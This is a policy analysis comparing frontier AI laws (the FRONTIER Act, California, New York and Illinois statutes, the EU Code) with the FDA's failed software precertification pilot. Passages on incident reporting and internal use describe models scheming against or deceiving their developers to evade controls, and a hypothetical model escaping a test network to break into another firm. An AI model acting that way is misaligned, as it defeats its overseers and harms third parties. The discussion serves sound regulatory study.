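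A company's tier is recalculated each month from its spending over the previous 36 months, which makes it hard to avoid a higher tier by delaying a large purchase from December to January. The bill also continues to cover a developer that trains a dangerous model and then runs short of money. The developer's earlier spending counts for up to three years, and after that it stays in the lowest tier permanently, because the bill covers any entity that "has trained" a frontier model. The test's weakness is that it counts only past spending, so a new laboratory spending $125 million a month would take eight months to reach $1 billion, however large its plans.

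The bill's new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the company thresholds but not lower them, as with the compute threshold. The official would review them at least every two years, and the bill says to set them so that they cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. But if smaller developers turned out to be dangerous, covering them would require a new Act of Congress.

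The July tiers may change before Congress votes. On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated bill, with the full text to follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The text was still unreleased on 29 November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described the main change, which would let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that the new version would also widen reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit duties when AI systems help to build their successors. None of these changes concerns the tiers, which is mild evidence that the dollar thresholds remain, but only the full text can confirm this. Obernolte had not signed on to the new version, so the two sponsors could also bargain over the thresholds.

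### Four invented companies

These tests differ most at the edges, which four invented companies can show.

- The established developer has $20 billion in annual revenue, spends $15 billion a year on AI development and has trained several models above 10^26 operations.
- The laboratory has raised several billion dollars from investors. It earns $10 million a year, has spent $1.5 billion a year for three years and has trained one model above 10^26.
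- The retailer has $80 billion in annual revenue and spends $150 million a year on AI, mostly to predict what customers will buy. It has trained no frontier model.
- The small firm earns $5 million a year. It downloads an open-weight model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, removes the safeguards with a little fine-tuning, and sells access to the result.

The last two rows of the table show what would happen if a law used revenue or valuation alone.

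| Rule | Established developer | Laboratory | Retailer | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause | In | In | Out | Out |
| California's SB 53 | In, heavier duties | In, lighter duties | Out | Unclear; lighter duties at most |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Top tier | Lowest tier | Out | Unclear; lowest tier at most |
| Anthropic's draft bill | In | In | Out | Out |
| Revenue above $500 million, alone | In | Out | In | Out |
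| Valuation above $1 billion, alone | In | In | In | Out |

Every rule covers the established developer, and the rules with a model test or a research-spending test exclude the retailer. A test based only on revenue or valuation would cover the retailer, which has no technology that frontier rules are meant to control. This is the main reason laws that use revenue also need a model test.

The laboratory's models may be as capable as the established developer's, and it may have fewer people working on security. Yet California would give it only the lighter duties because it has so few customers. The FRONTIER Act would do the same, which is more surprising because the bill is built around spending. The laboratory has spent $4.5 billion in three years, more than four times what the "large" tier requires, but the tier also requires it to have earned more than $50 million, and it has earned only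 $30 million. A company would be unlikely to turn away customers just to stay below that minimum, since the lost sales would probably cost more than compliance. The gap matters for laboratories that don't intend to sell anything until they have built a much more powerful system.

The revenue minimum might spare some nonprofit or academic projects, but few of those spend $1 billion. Changing the bill's "both" to "either" would not work at the present amounts, because any frontier developer with $17 million in annual revenue would then count as large. Anthropic's draft uses "either" with much higher amounts and covers the laboratory through its research spending. Congress could get a similar result by dropping the revenue test from the "large" tier.

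The FRONTIER Act's wording leaves it unclear whether the small firm would be covered. A model's total includes computing for "the original training run" and for any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On a broad reading, the modified model is still a frontier model because making it took more than 10^26 operations in total, so the small firm becomes a frontier developer by modifying it. On a narrow reading, only the small firm's own computing counts, and it used almost none. California's statute also adds fine-tuning to the original run, so it has the same ambiguity.

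Both readings have bad results. Suppose the retailer fine-tunes the same open-weight model to answer questions about deliveries. On the broad reading, this would make the retailer a large frontier developer in California, because its $80 billion in revenue is far above $500 million, and it would need a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act's spending test works better here than the revenue test. It would put the retailer in the lowest tier, because $450 million in AI spending over three years is well short of $1 billion. The narrow reading would exempt the retailer, but it would also leave the small firm with no duties when it sells a frontier model without safeguards.

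Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause leaves out the small firm however a court reads it. They would respond by regulating the company that trained the original model, including its decision to publish the weights. The FRONTIER Act also covers that decision, because it lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, for which the original developer must publish a report. The report may warn people, but it doesn't stop the small firm.

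### Splitting a company to avoid the threshold

A company-level trigger gives companies an incentive to restructure. A developer that spends $1.5 billion a year could split its research between two subsidiaries that each spend $750 million, then claim that neither meets Ball and Ramakrishnan's test. Their sample clause does not mention affiliates, so on its own it would leave this argument open.

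Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law has long dealt with companies that split themselves up to avoid legal obligations. Courts can "pierce the veil" of a company, disregarding its legal separateness when its owners have abused it. Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law has a test for treating nominally separate firms as a single employer, and banking regulators look at whether companies are under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such methods to work even better on AI, because so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt to split one up would be obvious.

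This is a good reply to the simple case, and the newer texts go further by writing it into their definitions. California's law and the FRONTIER Act both add a developer's figures to those of its affiliates, so the two subsidiaries would count as one group with $1.5 billion in spending, and nobody would have to prove that the owners acted in bad faith.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of "affiliate" has a flaw. It covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled by another through an intermediary, or is under common control with another through an intermediary. Such definitions normally cover control "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the July text would include a holding company that owns a laboratory through a second company, but might miss a parent that owns the laboratory directly, which is the most common arrangement. A court might reject the literal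 reading because the result is absurd, but Congress could remove the doubt with two or three words.

Companies that collaborate without common control are harder to cover. If three independent corporations each put $400 million a year into a shared model, they would spend $1.2 billion together, but an affiliate test would not combine their spending because no owner controls all three. A joint company set up to do the work would cross the threshold through its own spending. If they divide the work by contract instead, with one collecting data, one running the computers and one doing the reinforcement learning, each can say that it spent less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan briefly mention "related entities acting in concert" in their conclusion, which could cover such a group, but their sample clause has no test for it. The July bill also does not define "control", so a technology company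 that holds a large minority stake in a laboratory and supplies all its computing might or might not count as its affiliate.

These unusual structures would be awkward to run, and few companies would share valuable training methods with competitors just to avoid safety rules. A threshold measured over three years also makes any scheme more expensive, because the companies would have to keep it going for years. Evasion through corporate structure therefore looks manageable, as long as the law defines affiliates and control carefully.

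### When dangerous abilities spread

Ball and Ramakrishnan think a different objection may be more worrying. Dangerous abilities might spread so widely that models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. A law covering only the biggest spenders would then miss much of the danger. They accept that entity-based regulation might not be adequate in that case.

They still think rules for the leading companies would be necessary, because these companies would continue to create risks of their own. Some risks would be new, such as a sophisticated model scheming against its developer during training. Others would be more severe versions of familiar risks. For example, a frontier model could carry out much of the work on a weapon by itself when an older one could only give advice. Somebody would still need to investigate the newest systems, and the companies that build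 them are the obvious place to start. This reply justifies keeping rules for the leading companies, but it does little to address the risk from a group that uses an older model.

Abilities seem to spread quickly from frontier models to open ones. Epoch AI estimates that abilities seen at the frontier are likely to be available within a year in open models that run on a personal computer. Larger open models, which need a server, can presumably catch up sooner. The estimate is for general ability, so a particular dangerous skill could spread faster or more slowly, especially if developers remove the relevant data before training.

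A year is long enough for company-level rules to give useful warning. If a covered developer must report that its new model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the government may have some months to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same skill. But a year is too short to keep changing which companies the law covers. Under the July bill, a new threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule was published, which would take up half the year, on top of the time for drafting and public comment. The official could also only raise the threshold, while a spreading danger would call for lowering it.

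Lower thresholds would not solve the problem for long. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion to reach some dangerous ability. Falling chip prices would cut the cost of the computing by almost two-thirds in three years, and distillation from a larger model can reduce the computing needed up to tenfold. Together, these could soon bring the cost below $50 million. A spending threshold low enough to cover every developer able to spend that much would also cover many ordinary software companies.

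The 10^26 test helps a little by bringing small developers of very large models into the lowest tier of the California and federal schemes, whatever they spend, but it does not cover a distilled model that used far less computing. Foreign developers are another difficulty. The FRONTIER Act covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which is broad enough to include a foreign company that offers its model to Americans. But an American agency would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets, and it could not recall copies already downloaded.

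Ball and Ramakrishnan consider several other ways to deal with models behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of firms could build systems that pose a particular danger, such as helping with biological weapons, a second entity-based scheme could cover them, but the authors doubt that the number would stay manageable. Governments could also restrict who may possess or use powerful models, but that would threaten personal liberty and might achieve little without close cooperation between countries. They most firmly support investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI, which would work whichever company's model an attacker used. But they expect much of this defence to depend on frontier models, which would make it even more important to regulate the companies that build them.

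## What would a covered company have to do?

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider duties ranging from public disclosure to oversight like that of nuclear plants, with a licence for each site, continuous inspection, security clearances for staff and formal training for operators. In between, a company might have to write a risk management plan, appoint a chief risk officer who answers to the board, or consult outside auditors before an especially risky decision.

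American law still imposes relatively light duties. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), and New York's RAISE Act follows a year later (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and its main duties start in stages in 2027 and 2028. The three laws share whole paragraphs, and their heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

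The European Union combines the two approaches differently. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" triggers the duties, but they fall on the provider, the company that puts the model on the European market. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists the main duties as evaluating models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, and reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet these duties. Companies don't have to sign the Code, but one that doesn't has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

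### Reports at release and reports on a schedule

In all three states, a frontier developer has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. A small developer's report can fit on one page and lists the company's website and contact details, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on them. A large developer also summarizes its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in the "system card", the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

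No official has to approve the report before release. The developer also decides which modifications are substantial, because the statutes only require its safety framework to describe how it makes that decision. If two companies made the same change to similar models, only one might have to report it.

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative, a company would report regularly on new abilities and dangerous tendencies, and disclose major decisions between reports. The reports would also describe the tests the company had run, so a company that had run none would have to say so.

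Suppose a developer reports every three months under this scheme. In February, it connects an existing model to software that lets it work unattended for days. In March, it makes the model's tone friendlier. In April, it discovers that another model, which it has no plans to sell, is very good at finding flaws in software. The company would have to disclose the February decision at once and describe the April discovery in its next regular report, but it would not have to report the change in tone. Under a rule tied to releases, it would have to report the February change only if it classified the change as substantial, and it could keep the April discovery private as long as it did not release the model.

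Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a similar rule for model specs, documents that describe how a model is supposed to behave. A company would have to maintain an up-to-date public spec for every model it offered to the public. It could write one spec for all its models, as at least some laboratories do, or a separate one for each.

Calendar-based reports still depend on the company's judgement about what is "major", and regulators can't easily check a discovery that the company never wrote down. But these reports handle constant change better than release reports do, and a legislature could require both. Europe's Code of Practice already does something like this. Providers send the AI Office a report on a model before they put it on the market, and normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

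New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. The company files a disclosure statement with its names, addresses, contacts and significant owners, and pays a share of the cost of running the law. From January 2027, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will forbid large developers to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the Act doesn't allow the agency to reject a statement because the company's models seem unsafe. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

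### The safety framework

Under all three state laws, a large developer's central duty is to write a safety framework, publish it, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, reduces the risks it finds, reviews those measures before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, uses outside assessors, and responds to incidents. It must also cover security, internal governance, updates, the risks of internal use, and how the company applies recognized standards.

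The states leave developers to set their own thresholds. A developer might decide that a model becomes dangerous when it can help a trained biologist make a pathogen, or only when it can guide a complete beginner through every step. It could write either threshold into its framework and would then have to follow it. In the version of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework commits a violation, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation and raise it to $3 million for later ones.

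This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. An investigator can easily check whether a company ran a particular test it promised to run before every release, but almost any testing would satisfy a promise of "appropriate testing". New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* addresses this by requiring frameworks to describe the company's methods "in detail". California and Illinois left those words out. All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about a developer's management of catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

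The state penalties are small for companies of this size. OpenAI spent about $9 billion on research computing in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a $1 million penalty would equal about an hour of that spending. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. A lawsuit over a broken safety promise would also embarrass a company and might worry its customers, so the state penalties can do more than their size suggests. But the money alone probably won't deter a company that expects to gain a few weeks' lead by skipping a test.

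Smaller frontier developers face even less pressure, because the penalty provisions in all three statutes apply only to large developers. The hypothetical laboratory from the previous section, which spends $1.5 billion a year on AI and earns $10 million, could therefore ignore its duty to report incidents without a civil penalty unless a prosecutor found another law to use against it.

### Responsibility at the top

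None of the three states requires a company to appoint a chief risk officer or give its board a particular role in safety. A framework has to describe the company's "internal governance practices", but the company decides what they are. Illinois comes closest to regulating them, because outside auditors will have to assess whether a developer has designated senior people to carry out its safety duties and given them enough power.

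The EU Code is more specific and asks signatories to divide responsibility for systemic risk among several roles. People in the business are responsible for the risks they create, others monitor those risks and support the people responsible, internal auditors check the work, and part of the board or a similar body oversees the process. Large banks use a similar division. The main purpose of dividing responsibility this way is to make sure that the people who want to release a product aren't the only ones who judge whether it is safe.

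An officer's power matters more than their title. If a safety team finds a problem two days before a planned release, a chief risk officer who reports to the head of product has to persuade the person whose deadline is at stake. One who reports to the board, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, can take the disagreement to people less invested in the deadline. The board might still side with the product team, but it would know about the problem, and there would be a record of who made the decision.

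### Risks outside any model

Ball and Ramakrishnan's best argument for company-level duties is that some serious failures have nothing to do with a model's properties. Their examples are the theft of a training method, sabotage by badly vetted staff, and a developer secretly abolishing one of its main internal safeguards.

A regulator could test all of the company's models and find nothing wrong. Existing company-level laws would catch some of these failures but not others.

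The duties do least to prevent the theft of training methods. A framework has to describe how the company protects "unreleased model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. This requirement doesn't cover training methods, which an employee can memorize and take elsewhere. A foreign government that learned one could train its own powerful model without access to the developer's.

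Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that legislators can't easily fix this by listing the dangerous algorithms, because nobody knows in advance what they will look like, and foreign rivals could use the list to decide what to steal. A company-level rule could avoid this problem by requiring each developer to identify and protect its own most valuable methods, with confidential checks by an inspector. But a company that takes this seriously might restrict which researchers can talk to each other, which would slow its work, including on safety. Ball and Ramakrishnan say it isn't obvious whether or how to regulate such practices.

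The state laws only partly address sabotage. The duty to protect weights covers theft or tampering by insiders, but no provision requires a company to vet its staff or guard its monitoring software against insiders. An employee could disable the software that detects misbehaving models without touching any weights. A company could address this risk in the internal governance part of its framework, but it wouldn't have to. The EU Code calls for signatories to account for insider threats in their security measures.

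The state laws work best when a company wants to abandon a safeguard. If the safeguard is part of the company's framework, the company can't just stop using it, because that would violate the framework. It can lawfully weaken or remove the safeguard by changing the framework, but it has to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The laws don't offer this protection for a safeguard that was never in the framework, which is another reason why vague frameworks are a problem.

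Some risks arise from how a company combines its models. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a powerful model that can act on its own but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass a safety test, but together they might do what neither could alone. A law that required tests of only the stronger model, or separate tests of each, could miss this risk. Someone at the company who knows about both models would be more likely to notice it.

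### Models used inside the company

A company can take serious risks with a model it never releases. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on financial markets. The danger would depend partly on the model and partly on the trading strategy, the other software involved and the staff in charge.

All three states' laws cover a company's internal use of its models. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, a large developer must also send a state office a summary of any assessment it has made of these risks. These summaries are confidential and exempt from state public-records laws. They are the closest thing in current American law to the disclosure at set intervals that Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend.

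The duty leaves developers some latitude. California lets a developer choose a different "reasonable schedule" by notifying the state in writing, while New York requires the office to agree. The duty also covers only assessments that the company has made, so a company that made none would have nothing to summarize, although it might be breaking its own framework. The default interval of three months is also long for this industry. The leading model has typically kept its place for about seven weeks, so a developer could build a new model, use it heavily and replace it between two summaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan's extra duty to disclose major decisions between reports would help most with this problem.

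### Incident reports

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the state. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains for Illinois. In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

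The short deadlines get more attention than the definition, but the definition matters more. A critical safety incident means one of four things:

- someone steals, changes or gets into a frontier model's weights without permission, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
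- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Under this definition, if a foreign government stole a company's best model, the company might have no duty to report the theft until someone was hurt, however short the reporting deadline. By then, it might be impossible to connect the injury to the stolen copy.

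Suppose a company tests how well a model can hack computers on a network the company believes is sealed, but an engineer has mistakenly left an internet connection open. The model gets out, breaks into another business and copies some files, causing $2 million in damage. This is probably not a critical safety incident in any of the three states, because nobody tampered with the model's weights, the loss of control injured no one, and the damage is far below the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic. Unless the model also deceived its developer, the company would have no duty to report the incident under these laws, though other laws on computer crime or data breaches might apply.

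Legislators would probably want to know about such a case because it has several causes that could recur. The engineer's mistake is an organizational failure, and so is the company's failure to assign anyone to check the network or watch the test. But the model also did something wrong by carrying on after it reached a computer that was clearly not part of the exercise. Company-level duties could require a second person to check the network before each test. Only work on the model, and tests of how it behaves when it can exceed its instructions, would show whether it is likely to do this again. A regulator that looked only at the company's procedures might approve the corrected network and leave the model as it was.

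The definition would be fairly easy to widen. A duty to report any theft of frontier model weights, and any case in which a model gains unauthorized access to someone else's systems, would cover both examples. Offices with little experience of AI would then receive more reports, some of them about minor events. The EU Code has a longer list of incidents, which includes serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, including theft of its weights. Its deadlines depend on the harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

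### Whistleblowers

Someone inside a company is often the first to know that it has dropped a safeguard. In California and Illinois, a frontier developer can't punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or to their superiors. Large developers also have to run a channel for anonymous internal reports, send the person who made a report monthly updates on the company's response, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director who is accused in it.

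California's SB 53 also requires this anonymous channel, with monthly and quarterly updates, in almost identical words, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) is wrong to present it as going beyond California's law. If anything, California's protection is stronger. Once an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Employees who win can recover their lawyers' fees, and a court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. The Illinois law has none of these provisions and sets no penalty for retaliation, so an employee there would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. New York's law has no whistleblower rules.

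The special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security guard who saw a colleague carry out a hard drive might not qualify, and neither might an engineer on the sales team who learned that the company had skipped a test. General whistleblower laws may protect them, but the limit is strange, because the people most likely to notice a hidden problem may not work on safety.

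### Outside audits

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's rules on frameworks, reports and internal use. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

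The auditor must have experience with technical experts in frontier AI safety. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on company premises without taking notes.

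The auditor has to report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail. The company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and send a redacted copy to the state. The law doesn't clearly entitle officials to the unredacted report, so they might never read an auditor's description of a serious security weakness. There are good reasons to keep such details from the public, but much weaker ones to keep them from the officials who enforce the law.

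Cooley's description is a little generous, because auditors will mainly check whether a company follows its own framework. If the framework sets a high threshold for danger, a company can pass the audit with a model that most experts would consider dangerous. The auditor may recommend better policies, but the law doesn't require the company to adopt them. A company can also keep selling its models after a bad audit, though the attorney general can use the audit as evidence in a lawsuit, and journalists and customers can ask the company about it.

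Federal legislation may end the audit requirements, since the July version of the FRONTIER Act would override parts of the three state laws. Illinois lets companies meet its requirements by complying with an equivalent federal law, but only if that law requires independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's.

### Safety culture

Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats risk in practice. Two companies can have identical frameworks, but at one a junior engineer can stop a test that looks wrong, while at the other nobody dares to delay a launch.

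None of the three state laws requires a good safety culture, although whistleblower channels and audits may encourage one. The EU Code does ask signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture". The signs it lists include leaders who set an example, staff who can challenge decisions about risk, incentives that don't reward excessive risk-taking, and protection for people who report concerns to the authorities.

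Maintaining a good safety culture may be the most important duty, since every other duty depends on people carrying it out honestly. It is also the hardest to enforce. A regulator can check that a company surveyed its staff, but it's much harder to prove that employees felt free to answer truthfully. A central problem for the FDA's pilot was whether anyone could measure culture well enough to base legal decisions on it.

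| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report at release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, to the AI Office |
| Regular reports | Internal use, normally every three months | Same | Same | Most capable models, normally every six months |
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, from 2028 | Yes |
| Senior responsibility | Company decides | Company decides | Company decides; auditors assess it | Defined roles, including board-level oversight |
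| Security | Model weights, in the framework | Same | Same | Yes, including insider threats |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, as part of risk culture |
| Outside checks | No audit | No audit | Annual audit from 2028 | Outside evaluators test models, with exceptions |
| Safety culture | No | No | No | Yes |
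| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or 15 million euros, under the AI Act |

### Broad principles or detailed rules

Legislators can write most of these duties as broad principles or detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues give "AI systems should be safe and secure" as an example of a principle. Their example of a rule is a requirement that developers fine-tune models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training.

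Companies know exactly what a rule requires, and regulators can easily tell whether they have followed it. But rules go out of date, and companies may follow them exactly as written without caring whether they make anything safer. For example, a law that required reinforcement learning from human feedback would already look old, because developers now use newer kinds of reinforcement learning that go well beyond human feedback. Principles adapt better to change, but companies are less certain what they mean, and regulators have to work harder to enforce them.

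Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and adding rules over time, provided that regulators and outside experts closely watch how companies apply the principles and that governments urgently build up their own expertise. They assume that nobody yet understands the risks well, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are in the best position to improve them. But they also assume that developers' interests differ from the public's, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. If these assumptions are wrong, they say, a more rule-based approach might be better.

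The assumptions seem mostly right for dangerous abilities, where even the best tests are new. They fit other duties less well. Banks and nuclear plants have vetted their staff for decades, so regulators could write a rule requiring background checks for anyone with access to model weights without much AI research. Incident reporting also works better as a rule, because a company deciding whether to report its own mistake shouldn't have much room for interpretation. The states already set rules for deadlines and retaliation. They leave the content of safety frameworks to the companies, which is reasonable for now.

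The laws depart from this advice mainly on oversight. California relies on companies to write their own frameworks and report on themselves, requires no outside check, and sends the confidential summaries to an emergency services office. New York will have a new office within the department that regulates its banks and insurers. Pozza and colleagues note that this office can write rules, so it could tighten vague duties as it learns more. Illinois has added auditors but has given officials only limited access to the auditors' findings. A principle such as "manage catastrophic risk" means little unless someone outside the company can say that the company hasn't followed it.

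## Why could the FDA not certify software companies under its existing law?

The FDA regulates medical devices under a system that Congress set up in 1976, when most devices were physical objects. By 2017 many were software. A phone app that looks for signs of an irregular heartbeat can count as a medical device, and its maker may need the FDA's permission to sell it. The agency estimated that hardware makers change their products every few months or years, while software developers change theirs every few weeks or months.

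The FDA launched its precertification pilot in July 2017, and nine companies joined. A summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Initiates Software Precertification Pilot Program* (2017), quotes Commissioner Scott Gottlieb admitting that the agency's traditional approach was "not well suited" to digital health products. The eventual program was meant to certify good developers instead of reviewing each such product before sale.

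### The design and the tests

The FDA published two drafts of its design in 2018 and a fuller version in January 2019. This working model, *Software Precertification Program* (2019), had four parts:

- an "Excellence Appraisal", in which the FDA, or perhaps later an accredited private body, would examine how a company designs, tests and monitors its software;
- a decision, based on a product's risk, about whether it needed any review before sale;
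- a shorter review for products that did need one, leaving out whatever the FDA had already learned from the appraisal;
- monitoring of how the product performed once patients were using it.

Certification would be voluntary, and companies of any size could apply. Their products would still have to meet the same legal standard of safety and effectiveness as other companies' products. Certification would change only when and how the FDA got its evidence.

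In one of its two tests of the idea, FDA staff went back to products they had already reviewed and asked whether a summary of a company's appraisal could replace some of the software documents in the file. The agency's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), found that two kinds of summary could work: a short statement that the company was certified, which reviewers would accept without looking further, and a detailed report that they would study alongside the product. Summaries with an intermediate level of detail raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves. Lenz, a device-regulation specialist, points out in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* (2022) that a detailed report for each device might be as much work as the document it replaced.

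Second, volunteers submitted new products as usual, and the FDA was to compare its normal review with a mock file made up of the appraisal and a shorter review. The FDA still made every real decision through the normal review, so the pilot produced no evidence on whether certified companies would have sold safer or more dangerous software. The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022.

### A law that gives permission to devices

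The 1976 law divides devices into three classes. Class I devices, such as bandages, must meet only the general rules that apply to all devices. Class II devices must also meet "special controls", which are extra requirements for a particular type of device, such as a performance test. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, usually need full approval before sale.

A device's class largely determines how it gets to market. The maker of a typical class II device files a notice, called a 510(k), showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new type of device has nothing to be equivalent to, so it goes into class III automatically, even if it isn't very risky. If it poses low or moderate risk, the FDA can use the De Novo process to move it into class I or II and write any special controls it needs. Other companies can then sell similar devices by filing a 510(k).

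Device makers also have a duty as companies to run a quality system for design and manufacturing. But permission to sell applies to the device. The FDA can't let a company's next moderate-risk product skip the process the law requires for that type of product because the company is well run.

The agency therefore tried to build a company certificate out of device permissions. A second document from January 2019, also called *Software Precertification Program* (2019), set out the legal framework. The FDA would appraise a company and keep the records in a file. When the company had a new type of product, it would submit a De Novo request that left out everything already in the file, and it would confirm that it still followed the same procedures. The request would be legally complete because the FDA would already have the omitted information.

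If the FDA granted the request, it could write parts of the appraisal into the special controls for the new type of device. The company could then make a later change without another review if those controls addressed the risk of that change, which is how the scheme would have helped software makers move faster. The scheme probably used De Novo for this reason, since a 510(k) puts a product into an existing class whose controls are already written.

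### Where the plan broke down

The De Novo process left the FDA with few products to test because it is for classifying new types of device. The fourth version of a diabetes app already on the market, for example, would normally fall outside the pilot. Companies release updates like this all the time, and those updates were the main reason for the pilot. Only nine companies took part, and few had a suitable new product at the right time.

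Special controls caused a different problem. If one of the nine pilot companies made the first app that detects pneumonia from the sound of a cough, the FDA would classify this type of software and might set two special controls. One would require the app to reach a certain accuracy in a clinical study. The other would require its maker to track defects and withdraw faulty updates the way the FDA saw the first company do during its appraisal. A company outside the pilot that later developed a similar app would have to meet both controls to file a 510(k), even though the second came from another company's voluntary appraisal.

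In 2019 the FDA hoped to limit such controls to companies that chose to seek certification. By 2022 it had concluded that they would apply to any equivalent device, whoever made it. The final report doesn't explain this change, but special controls are supposed to be what makes a type of device safe enough for class II, and it is hard to argue that a control is necessary when one company makes the device and unnecessary when another does. The FDA could have kept the appraisal out of the controls, but then a certified company would have gained much less freedom to update its software.

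The FDA also could not demand most of the information it wanted about a company's practices and internal data, because the device law did not require companies to provide it. The nine companies volunteered a great deal, but each developed software and measured its work differently, and the FDA had trouble turning what it received into a consistent method.

The FDA also had a legal reason to limit the pilot to nine companies. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies, even if answering is voluntary. That approval normally takes some months, and the pilot lasted five years, so the FDA could have sought it. Al-Faruque's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (2022), an article for a society of regulatory professionals, therefore slightly overstates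 the limit in saying that the agency "could only accommodate nine participants". The other legal obstacles were more serious because the FDA couldn't have removed them by getting this approval.

Together, these limits meant that the FDA could try the scheme on only a handful of products, but any resulting rule would also have applied to companies outside the pilot.

### What the FDA concluded

The FDA determined that its approach was "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities". It still thought that regular appraisals and continuous data from companies could reduce the need to review individual devices, and it wanted Congress to create a new system alongside the existing one. But as Lenz noted, it said very little about what the new law should contain.

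The FDA also found two problems that a new statute alone would not have fixed. Its early appraisals were too vague to support decisions, and a company appraisal could not replace some checks on individual products.

Some people foresaw the legal problem. Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program*, a trade report published before the program's first full version, mentions a medical-technology group that wanted the FDA to get congressional approval first. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer whose clients are mostly established device companies, told Al-Faruque that he had warned the agency for years. He thought the FDA had wasted time and money on a program it should have known was not feasible, and he blamed the industry for encouraging it.

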